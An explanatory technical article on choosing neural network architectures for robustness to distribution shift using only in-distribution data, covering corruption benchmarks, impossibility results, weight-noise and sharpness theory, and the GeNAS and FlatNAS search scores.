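# Choosing neural network architectures for out-of-distribution robustness using only in-distribution data

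## What it means to choose an architecture without seeing shifted data

The architecture of a neural network is its fixed design, which includes the number and width of its layers, the operation each layer performs and how the layers connect. Training then sets the weights, the adjustable numbers inside that design. Neural architecture search (NAS) automatically chooses a design from a defined set of candidates, usually by accuracy on held-out in-distribution (ID) data, which come from the same distribution as the training set. Out-of-distribution (OOD), or shifted, data come from a different distribution, and the design that is most accurate on ID data may do badly on them.

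Suppose a designer has to pick one of 400 image classifiers for a roadside camera that counts lorries, cars and bicycles. She has fifty thousand labelled photographs from a pilot site, all taken in one dry summer. The camera will be used for ten years at sites nobody has chosen yet, and it will have to cope with fog, scratched lenses and at least one update that changes how the images are compressed. The best thirty classifiers score within a point of each other on held-out pilot photographs. Some of them may be much worse than others in fog, but she has no photographs of fog. To choose between them for robustness, she needs a proxy score, a number she can compute now that stands in for the accuracy she cannot measure. *FlatNAS* (Gambella, Pittorino and Roveri, 2024) works under this restriction, using only in-distribution data in its search.

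### How a search works

White, Safari and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Architecture Search*, a survey of the field, define the task as follows. Given a search space $A$ of candidate designs, a dataset, a training procedure and a budget of time or computation, find the design $a$ with the highest validation accuracy. In practice a search approximately solves

$$\min_{a \in A} L_{val}(w^*(a), a), \quad \text{where} \quad w^*(a) = \arg\min_w L_{train}(w, a).$$

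The right-hand part is ordinary training, which finds the weights $w$ with the lowest training loss for a given design. The left-hand part compares the trained designs by their validation loss. Both losses come from the same dataset, so the formula doesn't measure how well a design works in fog.

A search has three parts, a division that *HERCULES* (Gambella, Pittorino and Roveri, 2026), a more recent survey, still uses. The search space is the set of designs the search may return. Common spaces contain from a few thousand designs to more than 10^20, according to White and colleagues, and a search can only find a robust design if its space contains one. The search strategy determines which candidates to examine next. An evolutionary strategy, for example, keeps the better designs found so far, alters and recombines them, and tries the results. The performance estimate gives each candidate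 its score, and a proxy score for robustness is used at this step.

The obvious way to estimate each candidate's performance is to train it from scratch and test it, but this takes a great deal of computation. *From Federated Learning to Federated Neural Architecture Search* (2020) reports that one early search on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny images in ten classes, used 22,400 GPU-days, or about sixty-one years on a single GPU.

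Most of the methods that use less compute rely on a supernet, one large network that contains every candidate as a sub-network. A network with twenty layers and three possible filter sizes at each layer has about 3.5 billion candidates, but the supernet only has to hold sixty layer options. In one common recipe, each training step picks a candidate at random and updates only that candidate's weights. After training, the search can score any candidate using the weights it already has in the supernet. Training compute grows in proportion to the number of layer options, even though the number of candidates grows exponentially.

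Billions of designs share the same weights, which are a compromise between them. The method works only if candidates rank in roughly the same order with inherited weights as they would after separate training. White and colleagues cite three works that support this assumption and four against it, and conclude that it is hard to predict how far it will hold in a particular case. That debate is about ordinary accuracy. A search for robustness must also assume that the inherited weights preserve the ranking on shifted data.

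Some estimates take even less compute. A surrogate model learns from the candidates already scored and predicts the scores of the rest. A training-free score takes seconds to compute from an untrained or barely trained network.

### Four kinds of shift, and the test sets

"Shifted data" covers very different kinds of change. A corruption, such as motion blur, degrades the image without changing the scene. A natural change of source means new photographs of the same kinds of object from somewhere else, such as the second site on the designer's list. A new domain changes the style in which objects are depicted. *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Bai, 2022) uses PACS for this kind of shift, a dataset that shows the same classes of object as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

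The fourth and worst kind involves a spurious feature, which predicts the label in the training data but not after the shift. Sometimes the relation reverses. In Colored MNIST, a set of tinted handwritten digits, the link between colour and label is reversed at test time, so a classifier that relies on colour does worse than guessing. The same could happen in the roadside example if lorries passed the pilot site in the morning and cars in the evening, and the second site had the opposite timetable, because the classifier could have learned to use the angle of the light.

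A method that works on one kind of shift may not work on another. Bai reports that training methods designed to find features that stay predictive across environments typically do well on datasets like Colored MNIST but fail on shifts that introduce new styles.

Most experiments on architecture and robustness use some of the following test sets. Five of these sets are based on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

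| Test set | Contents | Kind of shift | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10 test images with added distortions | Corruption | 10 |
| ImageNet-C | ImageNet validation images with added distortions | Corruption | 1,000 |
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs, gathered by the original procedure | Change of source | 1,000 |
| ImageNet-A | Unedited photographs that trained classifiers tend to get wrong | Change of source | 200 |
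| ImageNet-R | Paintings, cartoons and other renditions | New domain | 200 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches | New domain | 1,000 |

Not everyone uses the labels in the third column. ImageNet-A is hard to place because its photographs were chosen for being difficult to classify. Ho, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, group it with sketches under "natural" shifts, as opposed to shifts produced by an algorithm. None of the six sets was designed to include a reversed spurious feature, so good results on all of them would not show how a model handles a case like the lorry timetable.

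Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built the two corruption sets in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied fifteen types of noise, blur, weather and digital distortion at five severities each, producing 75 damaged versions of every image. ImageNet-V2 is a gentler shift, which *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) created by repeating the original collection process as closely as possible. Accuracy still fell clearly on the new photographs, although the order of the models hardly changed.

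Mean corruption error (mCE) is a network's error averaged over corruption types and severities, so lower is better. Two versions are in circulation. Hendrycks and Dietterich first divide the errors on each corruption by those of AlexNet, an older network, because some corruptions are much harder than others:

$$mCE = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{AlexNet}_{s,c}}.$$

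Here $E_{s,c}$ is the error on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Gambella and colleagues average the raw errors in FlatNAS, without the division, while *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports the average both ways. An mCE of 30 in one paper and 77 in another may therefore not be comparable.

Neither version separates robustness from general competence. ResNet-50, a widely used design, has an AlexNet-scaled mCE of 76.7%, so it makes roughly three quarters of AlexNet's errors on corrupted images. But it also makes far fewer errors on clean images (23.9% against 43.5%). When Hendrycks and Dietterich counted only the errors that corruption adds, ResNet-50 scored 105% of AlexNet's figure, which is slightly worse. The designer of the roadside camera mostly wants few errors in total, but somebody who wants to know what makes a design robust has to look at the added errors too.

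Papers on NAS also use "robustness" to mean resistance to adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an input that an attacker computes to fool a particular network. Adversarial robustness measures worst-case performance, whereas corruption error is an average over damage that wasn't designed to fool the network. Much of the work on robust architecture search concerns attacks, so its findings don't automatically apply to corruptions.

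### What belongs to the architecture

A network's accuracy in fog depends on its design, its training method, its training data, and chance. The other factors can matter as much as the design. When Hendrycks and Dietterich replaced ResNet-50 with a related design, ResNeXt-50, mean corruption error (mCE) fell from 76.7% to 68.2%. When they instead kept ResNet-50 and added artistically restyled images to its training set, mCE fell to 69.3%. Someone comparing two downloaded networks, one with the newer design and one with the richer training data, could easily attribute a difference in robustness to the wrong cause.

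The training method causes the same problem within a search. *NERO-Net* (2026) notes that many searches for attack-resistant designs use adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered to fool it, and that this makes the design's own contribution hard to isolate. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that seeks weights whose neighbours also have low loss, raises the same issue for shifted data. If a search trains its candidates with SAM but the baseline is trained without it, the comparison mixes the effect of the design with the effect of SAM. Retraining the baseline's design with SAM fixes this.

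Size is part of the architecture, but it needs to be ruled out as the explanation when a search returns a robust network. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's tests, moving from DenseNet-121 to the larger DenseNet-161 cut mean corruption error from 73.4% to 66.4%. The search may have found only a bigger network, which a designer could choose without searching. Comparisons between networks with similar numbers of parameters are more informative.

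A design's measured performance also varies with the random weights from which training starts, as *Automated Architecture Design for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) notes. This matters more as the number of candidates grows. If changing the random seed moves accuracy by half a point, and thirty designs sit within one point of each other, the design that ranks first after a single run of each is there partly by luck. A clean test of architecture would therefore hold the data and training procedure fixed, vary only the design, and train each design with several seeds. Supernets make it easy to hold the training fixed, but every candidate then depends on the same training run, so they share the seed's effect and comparing them doesn't reveal it.

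### How strict "in-distribution only" is

Authors who say that a search avoids shifted data may mean quite different things.

On the strictest reading, the designer chooses an architecture using only her summer photographs, which come from one distribution, and does not alter them. She can still probe the trained network, for instance by adding random noise to its weights and measuring how much the error rises, because that changes the network, not the data.

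A looser reading allows artificial alteration. The designer may blur her photographs, recolour them, or train a second network to generate difficult variants, and then score each candidate architecture on the altered images. The search uses no images from the future sites, but its value depends on her guess about what those sites will look like. A final test on blurred images is hardly unseen if she also used blur in the search, and if the test involves some other change, the alteration may not help. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on one type of blur was not enough to handle other blurs. The line between this reading and the strict one is unclear, since nearly everyone crops and mirrors training images. Hendrycks and Dietterich permit that, as well as training with distortions outside their benchmark, but they discourage training on the benchmark's own corruptions.

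The loosest reading allows several labelled source domains. The search might use photographs, paintings and cartoons, each labelled by domain, and the chosen architecture would then be tested on sketches. Bai describes access to several training sets from different environments as the usual setting for research on OOD generalisation. The designer can hold back one source domain and see which candidates perform well on it, which gives the search information about the effects of a shift. The roadside designer, with data from one site and one summer, has no such labels. NAS-OoD, the search method in Bai's thesis, combines source domains with generated images, while Gambella and colleagues note in their survey that FlatNAS needs no domain labels. Because the two methods use different information, success with one is weak evidence that the other will work.

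The restriction to in-distribution data applies to only some stages of the work. It covers the search, including the training of any supernet, because candidates inherit what the supernet learned. It does not cover the final evaluation, which measures performance on shifted data. Between the two, designers tune the search's own settings, such as how much weight to give robustness against accuracy, and they can easily end up using shifted data to do so. Gambella and colleagues compare three values of such a weight by error on CIFAR-10-C, although each search used only clean images. Reporting all three results is fair, but recommending the best value uses a little information from the test set, which a designer without shifted data would not have.

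Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four extra corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for validation, so that researchers can tune without using the main fifteen. A search tuned on those four still uses shifted data, so it satisfies only the looser reading of the restriction to in-distribution data.

### Why anyone would accept the restriction

The best reason to choose an architecture without using shifted data is that the designer does not know what the shift will be. Photographs of fog would help her prepare for fog, but they might mislead her about a different shift, such as an update to the image compression.

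Shifted data also take work to collect and label, and testing each candidate architecture on them takes computation. ImageNet-C contains 3.75 million images, compared with 50,000 in the clean validation set, so one full pass takes 75 times as long, and a search may need hundreds of passes.

Researchers also choose architectures without shifted data so that the shifted test set remains a fair measure of robustness. Hendrycks and Dietterich warn that fitting their corruptions directly would lead people to overestimate robustness. It is less clear how much repeated use of a test set distorts results. In the ImageNet-V2 experiment, the models with the highest accuracy on the heavily used original test sets were still the best on fresh ones. But researchers had published those designs over several years, and an automatic search that compares thousands of candidates on one shifted set is much more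 likely to overfit to it.

These reasons do not always apply. A designer who can cheaply collect a few hundred labelled images from the real target distribution has little reason to ignore them.

### Comparing two rankings

Researchers still need shifted data to test whether a proxy score works. They rank a set of networks by the proxy and by accuracy on shifted data, then measure how well the two rankings agree. The usual measure is Kendall's tau, which ranges from -1 (reversed order) to 1 (identical order), with 0 meaning no relation.

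For example, four networks A, B, C and D might have ID accuracies of 94, 93, 92 and 91%, and score 70, 64, 67 and 58% in fog. Of the six possible pairs, five have the same order in both rankings and one, B and C, is reversed. Tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total, which here is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. When there are no ties, (1 + tau)/2 is the chance that a randomly chosen pair has the same order in both rankings, here five in six. At a tau of 0.3, the chance is only 65%, compared with 50% if the rankings were unrelated.

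Tau weights all pairs equally, but a designer cares most about the order of the top networks. If the fog scores were instead 66, 70, 64 and 58%, only A and B would be swapped, and tau would again be 0.67. In the first case, the network with the best ID accuracy was also the best in fog. Here it would score four points below the best. Ho and colleagues compute tau over 1,000 networks at a time. At that scale, tau can be decent even when the order is almost random among the top few dozen networks, which are the only ones a search would return.

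## What theory says in-distribution data can and cannot reveal

In-distribution data do not determine which shift will occur, so no score computed from them can rank networks correctly under every shift. A score may still rank them well under a limited family of shifts. There is a mathematical reason to expect this for small changes to an image. Such a change can affect a network in the same way as a small change to its weights, and the designer can test weight changes without new images.

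### Two networks and two possible sites

Suppose the designer only has to tell lorries from cars, and two coincidental features of the pilot site each predict the correct label 95% of the time. The first is the angle of the light, because lorries mostly pass in the morning, as in the earlier example. The second is the lane, because lorries mostly keep to the near one. Two networks with different architectures are trained there, and network A learns to classify by the light while network B learns to classify by the lane. The camera may later move to a site where either the timetable or the lane pattern is reversed.

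| Accuracy | Pilot site | Timetable reversed | Lanes reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A (light) | 95% | 5% | 95% |
| Network B (lane) | 95% | 95% | 5% |

The designer now computes a proxy score for each network, which may use the pilot photographs, the architectures, the trained weights and any amount of added noise. All of these are the same whichever site comes next. The score therefore ranks the two networks the same way for both sites, and at one of them the higher-ranked network is wrong 95% of the time. If the two sites are equally likely, the designer has only a 50% chance of choosing the better network, whatever score is used.

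She should look for a network that relies on the vehicle's shape, but her reason for trusting shape is that she knows what a lorry is. If shape also predicts the label 95% of the time, nothing in the pilot data identifies it as the safe feature. Hedging between light and lane doesn't help much either. A network that weighted them equally, and guessed whenever they disagreed, would get about 50% accuracy at either site (if the two features err independently), which is the average of 5% and 95%.

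Despite this argument, proxy scores may still work in practice, because real shifts are not symmetrical. If timetables vary between sites more often than lanes do, a score that happens to favour B will usually be right. That success would depend on a fact about roads that the pilot photographs don't contain. Labelled photographs from a second site with a different timetable would supply that fact.

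### The published impossibility results

Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved a similar result for learners that have more information than the roadside designer. Their learner sees labelled source data and unlabelled target data, as if the designer also had unlabelled photographs of the new site. They examined three assumptions that might make learning succeed: the source and target inputs look alike, some available classifier does well on both distributions, and any given input has the same label probabilities in both, which is called covariate shift. If either of the first two fails, the remaining assumptions cannot guarantee success, whatever the algorithm. So even a fixed labelling rule, which the two-feature example lacks, would not be enough to guarantee that the designer succeeds.

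They also studied a common remedy, which gives more weight to training examples that resemble the target inputs. They found pairs of tasks that look identical to the learner, yet reweighting greatly improves the result in one and makes it much worse in the other.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) addresses the designer's problem, which is to predict accuracy rather than adapt a classifier. It shows that, with no restriction on the classifier, target accuracy is identifiable only if the assumptions about the shift leave exactly one possible relation between target inputs and target labels. This holds even with complete knowledge of the source distribution and the target inputs.

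In a small example, a classifier calls every long vehicle a lorry. At the pilot site, half the vehicles are lorries, and 90% of lorries and 30% of cars look long, so the classifier is wrong 20% of the time. Unlabelled photographs from a new site show that the share of long vehicles has risen from 60% to 78%. One explanation is label shift, in which the mix of classes changes but each class looks the same as before. Lorries must then make up 80% of the traffic, and the error falls to 14%. Another explanation is covariate shift, in which a long vehicle is a lorry exactly as often as before, and the error rises to about 22%. The photographs fit both explanations, so a method that estimates the error correctly under one will get it wrong under the other. Garg and colleagues prove the same for mixtures of two bell curves.

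Garg and colleagues' result does not by itself rule out a good ranking, because ranking two networks takes less information than estimating the accuracy of either. The two-feature argument does rule one out. The same paper by Garg and colleagues also shows that accuracy estimation can work in practice even though it is impossible in general. Their simple estimator finds the confidence threshold at which the share of validation images below it equals the classifier's error rate, then counts how many unlabelled target images fall below the same threshold. Across corruptions, new photographs and renditions, it estimated target accuracy two to four times more accurately than earlier methods, so many of the shifts that people test are evidently easier than the worst case. However, the estimator needs photographs from the new site, which the designer does not have.

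### Underspecification in real networks

Networks A and B are hypothetical. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested whether real networks with equal accuracy differ so much after a shift. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors with nearly equal error on held-out ID data. This becomes a problem when those predictors behave differently on data from other distributions.

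They trained fifty copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. On clean validation images, the copies' accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On pixelated images at the highest severity, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times the spread on clean images. The standard deviation was smaller under other shifts, at 0.8 points for reduced contrast, 0.7 for motion blur, 0.3 for brightness and 0.2 on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual positions and settings. The copies' ranking on clean images was a poor guide to their ranking on corrupted ones, since every confidence interval for the correlation included zero.

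A larger network trained on far more data had the same problem. Thirty versions of a ResNet-101x3 shared one pre-training run on 300 million images and were then fine-tuned with different seeds. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.1 points on clean images and 1.9 points on images with reduced contrast.

All fifty copies have the same architecture, so for an architecture search all of this variation is noise. Suppose two designs truly differ by 2.4 points on pixelated images, and each varies between seeds as much as ResNet-50 did. If the designer trained each design once and tested both on pixelated images, the better one would come out ahead only about three times in four. Even a direct test is therefore an unreliable measure of the quantity that a proxy score is meant to predict.

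D'Amour and colleagues also give a theoretical version, for a network with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed. When the network, the data and the input dimension are all very large, two independent draws of those weights give the same ID error. But each draw is vulnerable to shifts in a different direction, so a small shift in the average input can triple the error of one network and hardly affect the other. This is the two-feature argument again, except that nobody built the two features into the data. However, the shift here is chosen to do harm, unlike a natural shift such as fog.

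Their genetics example is closer to a choice between designs, because the predictors differ in which inputs they use. They built 1,000 linear predictors of eye pressure from British genetic data, each using a different selection of variants from groups of nearly interchangeable ones. All had similar accuracy on held-out British data. The rank correlation between their accuracy on that data and on non-British participants was 0.135.

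In these examples ID accuracy fails to separate good predictors from bad ones, but it can also favour the one that does worse out of distribution. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks carry real information about the diagnosis, so a network that ignores them is less accurate on ID data and would be rejected by a search that maximises ID accuracy.

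### How a change in the input becomes a change in the weights

The argument for weight noise starts from a single linear layer, which multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. Let a corruption add a small change $d$ to the input. Then

$$W(x+d) = \left(W + \frac{W d\, x^\top}{|x|^2}\right)x.$$

Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms this, because $x^\top x$ equals $|x|^2$, which cancels and leaves $Wx + Wd$. The corrupted input therefore has the same effect as the clean input passing through a slightly different layer.

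The size of the weight change is $|Wd|/|x|$, which is at most $|d|/|x|$ times the size of $W$. If $|x| = 10$ and $|d| = 0.5$, the weights change by at most 5%. For instance, a layer with one output and weights $(2, 1)$ maps the input $(8, 6)$ to 22. Adding $d = (0.3, -0.4)$ to the input raises the output to 22.2, and so does changing the weights to $(2.016, 1.012)$ instead. This changes the weights by only 0.9%, because the two components of $d$ contribute $0.6$ and $-0.4$ to the output and mostly cancel.

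The result extends to deep networks of fully connected layers. If the altered first layer produces the same output on the clean image as the original layer does on the corrupted one, the later layers receive the same input in both cases, and the network gives the same answer. So if no change of up to 5% in the first layer's weights can flip the network's decision on an image, no change of up to 5% in the input can either.

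Architecture searches use a weaker test. FlatNAS, for example, adds random noise to a trained network's weights and measures how much the error rises. This noise differs from the equivalent weight change in two ways.

The equivalent change depends on the image. The matrix $W d\, x^\top/|x|^2$ has rank one, so every row is a multiple of the image $x$, and it reproduces the corruption only for that image. A search, by contrast, draws one set of noise and applies it to every image in the test.

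The equivalent change, a rank-one matrix, also acts only along $x$, while independent random noise of the same total size spreads over every input direction. In a layer with 1,000 inputs, the noise typically moves the output about 32 times less (the square root of 1,000). A search can increase the noise to compensate, but it will still test mostly directions unrelated to the corruption. If a layer has learned to cancel a distortion $d$ completely, so that $Wd = 0$, the equivalent weight change is zero, but random weight noise does as much damage as ever. A score based on random noise therefore doesn't measure that kind of robustness.

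Convolutional layers add a further difficulty because they apply the same small filter at every position, so a single change to the filter would have to reproduce the corruption everywhere. A 3×3 filter on a colour image has 27 weights, and a 32×32 image has 1,024 positions. Each position gives one equation, and 1,024 equations in 27 unknowns usually have no exact solution.

Some corruptions, however, are equivalent to a weight change. A fixed blur is a linear operation that replaces $x$ by $Gx$ for some matrix $G$. In a fully connected layer, $W(Gx) = (WG)x$ for every $x$, so changing the weights from $W$ to $WG$ has the same effect as blurring every image. Random weight noise will resemble this particular change only by chance.

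### Training with multiplicative noise

Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving robustness to corruptions with multiplicative weight perturbations*, use a different equivalent change, which multiplies each weight by its own factor. For one neuron with weights $w$,

$$w^\top(x+d) = \left(w \circ \left(1 + \frac{d}{x}\right)\right)^\top x,$$

where $\circ$ and the division work component by component. In the example above the factors are 1.0375 and 0.933, and the output is again 22.2. The formula breaks down wherever a component of $x$ is zero, which is common inside networks whose activation function sets negative values to zero.

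From this they derive a bound on the loss over a whole corrupted training set. That loss is at most the loss on clean images under some multiplicative weight change, plus a constant times the squared size of the weights. The proof requires that the corruption moves no image further than a fixed distance and that the loss has a smooth gradient with respect to the input. It covers plain feedforward networks without normalisation or attention layers. The theorem guarantees that a suitable weight change and constant exist, but not that the constant is small. The designer doesn't know the weight change for an unseen corruption, so Trinh and colleagues train with random ones and assume that robustness to these simulated changes carries over to real corruptions. They support this assumption with experiments but don't prove it.

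Their training method, DAMP, multiplies every weight by a random factor close to one at each training step. They compared it with SAM, ASAM and dropout, which switches off random units during training. ASAM is a variant of SAM that scales the neighbourhood to the size of each weight, and they show that it in effect trains against the worst multiplicative change to the weights instead of a random one. The errors below are for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, averaged over three seeds.

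| Method | Clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 23.6% | 61.7% | 78.3% | 95.7% |
| DAMP | 23.8% | 58.6% | 76.3% | 96.2% |
| SAM | 23.2% | 60.2% | 77.5% | 96.6% |
| ASAM | 22.8% | 58.9% | 76.4% | 96.8% |

DAMP cuts corruption error by 3.1 points compared with dropout, leaves clean error almost unchanged, and needs half the training computation of SAM or ASAM. The differences exceed the variation between seeds, which is at most 0.2 points on ImageNet-C. This variation is far smaller than the spread D'Amour and colleagues found on severe pixelation, presumably because ImageNet-C error here averages over all corruptions and severities. The improvement on sketches is more than the theorem explains, since a sketch is a large change to a photograph. DAMP, SAM and ASAM all do slightly worse than dropout on ImageNet-A.

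The type of noise matters for architecture search. When Trinh and colleagues added noise to the weights instead of multiplying the weights by it, robustness was only slightly better than with ordinary training. One likely reason is that the effect of added noise of a fixed size depends on the scale of the weights. In many networks, doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's leaves every output unchanged but changes how much damage this noise does. Multiplicative noise scales with the weights, so its effect stays the same. Two architectures can easily differ in the scale of their weights, and a score that uses fixed-size noise could rank them by that difference.

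These results show that training with weight noise makes a given architecture more robust to corruption, but they don't establish whether the architecture that tolerates weight noise best also tolerates corruptions such as fog best. In the paper's one comparison between architectures, a small vision transformer and ResNet-50 trained with DAMP reach almost the same clean error (23.75% and 23.8%), but the transformer has a lower ImageNet-C error (55.6% against 58.6%). The architecture may not explain the whole difference, because the transformer trained for 200 epochs and ResNet-50 for 90, and the transformer's result comes from a single run.

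### A bound on shifted error from sharpness

Bounds on a model's error under distribution shift usually start with its source error and add penalties for the difference between source and target. A classic bound goes back to *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues, 2010). In the version in *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024), one penalty measures how far apart the two distributions are, and another measures how much their labelling rules disagree. Neither penalty depends on how the network reached its solution.

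Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, bring in the trained network itself. Imagine dividing the space of all labelled images into $K$ cells, so that within a cell the network's loss never differs by more than $\epsilon$ from its loss on a training example there. If the loss lies between 0 and $M$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

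$$L_T \le \hat{L}_S + M\,\Delta(S,T) + 2\epsilon + 3M\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln 2 + 2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

$L_T$ is the expected loss on shifted data, $\hat{L}_S$ is the training loss and $n$ is the number of examples from each distribution. The distance $\Delta(S,T)$ adds up the differences between the shares of source and target examples in each cell, so it is zero if a shift only moves images within their cells. The designer can calculate the training loss and, once she has chosen $K$, the last term, but she can't calculate $\Delta(S,T)$ without target data.

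The bound correctly separates networks A and B at a new site, but only through the distance $\Delta(S,T)$, the one term that needs data from that site. Four cells are enough to make $\epsilon$ zero for each network, because A's loss is determined by the light and the label, and B's by the lane and the label. The training loss, $\epsilon$ and the sampling term are then the same for both networks. At the site with the reversed timetable, $\Delta(S,T)$ is 1.8 for A and 0 for B, and at the site with reversed lanes these values are swapped.

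Sharpness enters through $\epsilon$. This quantity covers every possible image in a cell, including unseen ones, so Zou and colleagues replace it by something they can compute from training data. They define sharpness $\kappa$ as the squared length of the weight vector times the sum of the loss's curvatures in all weight directions, and prove that

$$\epsilon \le \frac{\rho^2}{2L^2}\left(\left[n' + O\!\left(\frac{p}{m}\right)\right]\kappa + \frac{4\rho}{3}\right).$$

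In this formula, $p$ is the number of input dimensions, $m$ is the number of hidden units and $n'$ is at most the number of training examples. $L$ bounds how fast the curvature can change within a cell. The ratio $\rho/L$ bounds how far the worst training example in a cell lies from a minimum of the loss. A flatter network has a smaller $\kappa$ and therefore a lower upper bound on $\epsilon$.

The assumptions are restrictive, and no architecture that a search would return for the roadside camera meets them. The network has one hidden layer of fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the output weights. The loss must be smooth within every cell, and the worst training example must lie close to a minimum. Even then, the inequality holds only with a certain probability over the random weights. Zou and colleagues prove similar relations for ridge regression and a simple two-layer linear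 network, but they say a general theorem is still missing.

The numbers are also discouraging. With 50,000 photographs, 1,000 cells, a loss of at most 1 and 95% confidence, the sampling term alone is 0.50. A thousand cells is a very coarse division of all possible road scenes, so $\epsilon$ would be large too. Using more cells reduces $\epsilon$ but raises the sampling term.

Even a tight bound would not necessarily rank architectures correctly, because the network with the lower bound can have the higher error. The cells depend on the network, so $\Delta(S,T)$ does not cancel in a comparison of two designs. Flatness can also reflect a network that has learned too little, so a search that rewards insensitivity to shift must also reward accuracy. In their ridge regression experiment, Zou and colleagues train a linear predictor and then gradually rotate the true rule away from the one it learned.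 Stronger regularisation gives flatter solutions whose loss rises less as the rule rotates. Extreme regularisation produces a predictor that always outputs zero, whose loss does not rise at all. In the idealised case, a predictor that has learned the original rule perfectly still has lower loss than the zero predictor until the rule has rotated by 60 degrees.

### Guarantees from source data since 2025

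Newer theory states the necessary assumptions more exactly but still needs them, and several bounds include an explicit distance to the target. In a preprint, *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?*, Zheng (2026) proves that strong regularisation tightens the part of the bound that depends on source data. The remaining term grows with the distance between the source and target distributions, and Zheng concedes that it cannot be reduced during learning. At its largest, this term is more than twice the maximum possible loss, so the bound is useless for a distant target. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) breaks the source part of its bound into quantities that a learner can measure, but also adds a distance from the unseen target to the mixture of sources.

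Other work assumes that source and target domains come from a common process. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) defines a quantity called the domain shattering dimension, which determines, up to logarithmic factors, how many training domains a learner needs. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Stochastic Optimization* (2026) builds a set of plausible distributions around the sources and bounds the chance that a new distribution from the same process falls inside it. A larger set gives a stronger guarantee but leads to more cautious decisions. Both results would help a designer who had photographs from thirty sites, but she can't tell how much sites vary if all her photographs come from one site in one dry summer.

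A guarantee can also rest on a condition that nobody can check in advance. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement*, a 2026 paper on domain generalisation, bounds the worst-case loss over a set of plausible targets, provided that the target satisfies such a condition. If the condition fails, the bound worsens in proportion to how badly it fails. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats it as settled that source data alone cannot give guarantees without further assumptions when the target contains inputs that the source never produces, such as fog in this case.

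Labelled target data make the choice much easier. *Rural Readiness* (2026) shows that if at least one predictor in a finite set makes no mistakes on the target, a learner can ignore the source and pick any predictor that fits a labelled target sample. The sample size needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of predictors. For the designer's 400 trained networks, the textbook version of this calculation gives about 180 labelled photographs from the new site for her to be 95% confident of picking a network with at most 5% error. No real classifier is likely to be perfect in fog, so she would need more than 180, but hardly more than she could label in a few days.

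### Which shifts the positive results cover

The results that favour weight noise and flatness apply to small input changes that do not affect the label. Mild sensor noise and light compression are the clearest cases. If the pixels of an image have a root-mean-square value of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.025 gives the 5% change of the worked example. Pixel noise ten times stronger gives a 50% change, and a network's behaviour under slight weight noise reveals little about how it handles a change that large. Pixel distance can also be misleading, because moving a photograph sideways by a few pixels changes many of the values a great deal, although a person sees the same picture.

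The bound by Zou and colleagues covers new photographs from a similar site only to the extent that each cell contains about the same share of new photographs as of old ones. Sketches and paintings fall into cells that contain no photographs, so the distance $\Delta(S,T)$ reaches its maximum of 2 and the bound exceeds the largest possible loss. DAMP's two-point gain on sketches suggests that noise tolerance may help there anyway, but no theorem described here predicts that gain.

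The positive results do not cover a spurious feature whose correlation with the label reverses, even though every photograph at the new site may look ordinary. Network A, which relies on the light, could keep its 95% accuracy on pilot photographs with heavy noise added to its weights and still mislabel nearly every lorry that passes in the evening.

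## Search experiments that score architectures by adding noise to their weights

GeNAS and FlatNAS are searches that score each candidate architecture by adding noise to its weights. Both returned networks that did better on shifted images than networks chosen for accuracy alone. But the published results don't show that noise tolerance was the reason. Most of the GeNAS score's ability to rank architectures comes from ordinary validation loss. On CIFAR-10, the best FlatNAS network tolerates weight noise only slightly better than a competing network whose error on corrupted images is five points higher.

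### The GeNAS score

Jeong, Yu and colleagues, in *GeNAS* (2023), train a supernet and give each candidate the weights it inherits from it. They then add random Gaussian noise to those weights at several increasing levels, $\sigma_1 < \sigma_2 < \dots < \sigma_t$, and record the validation loss $L$ at each level. A candidate with weights $w$ gets the score

$$F(w) = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}\left|\frac{L(w+N(\sigma_{i+1})) - L(w+N(\sigma_i))}{\sigma_{i+1}-\sigma_i}\right| + \lambda\left|\frac{L(w+N(\sigma_1))}{\sigma_1}\right|\right)^{-1}.$$

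$N(\sigma)$ is noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The sum adds up how steeply the loss changes from one noise level to the next, so a flat minimum gives a small sum and a high score. The last term uses the loss at the lowest noise level to measure how deep the minimum is, and $\lambda$ sets the term's weight. An evolutionary strategy then searches for the candidate with the highest score.

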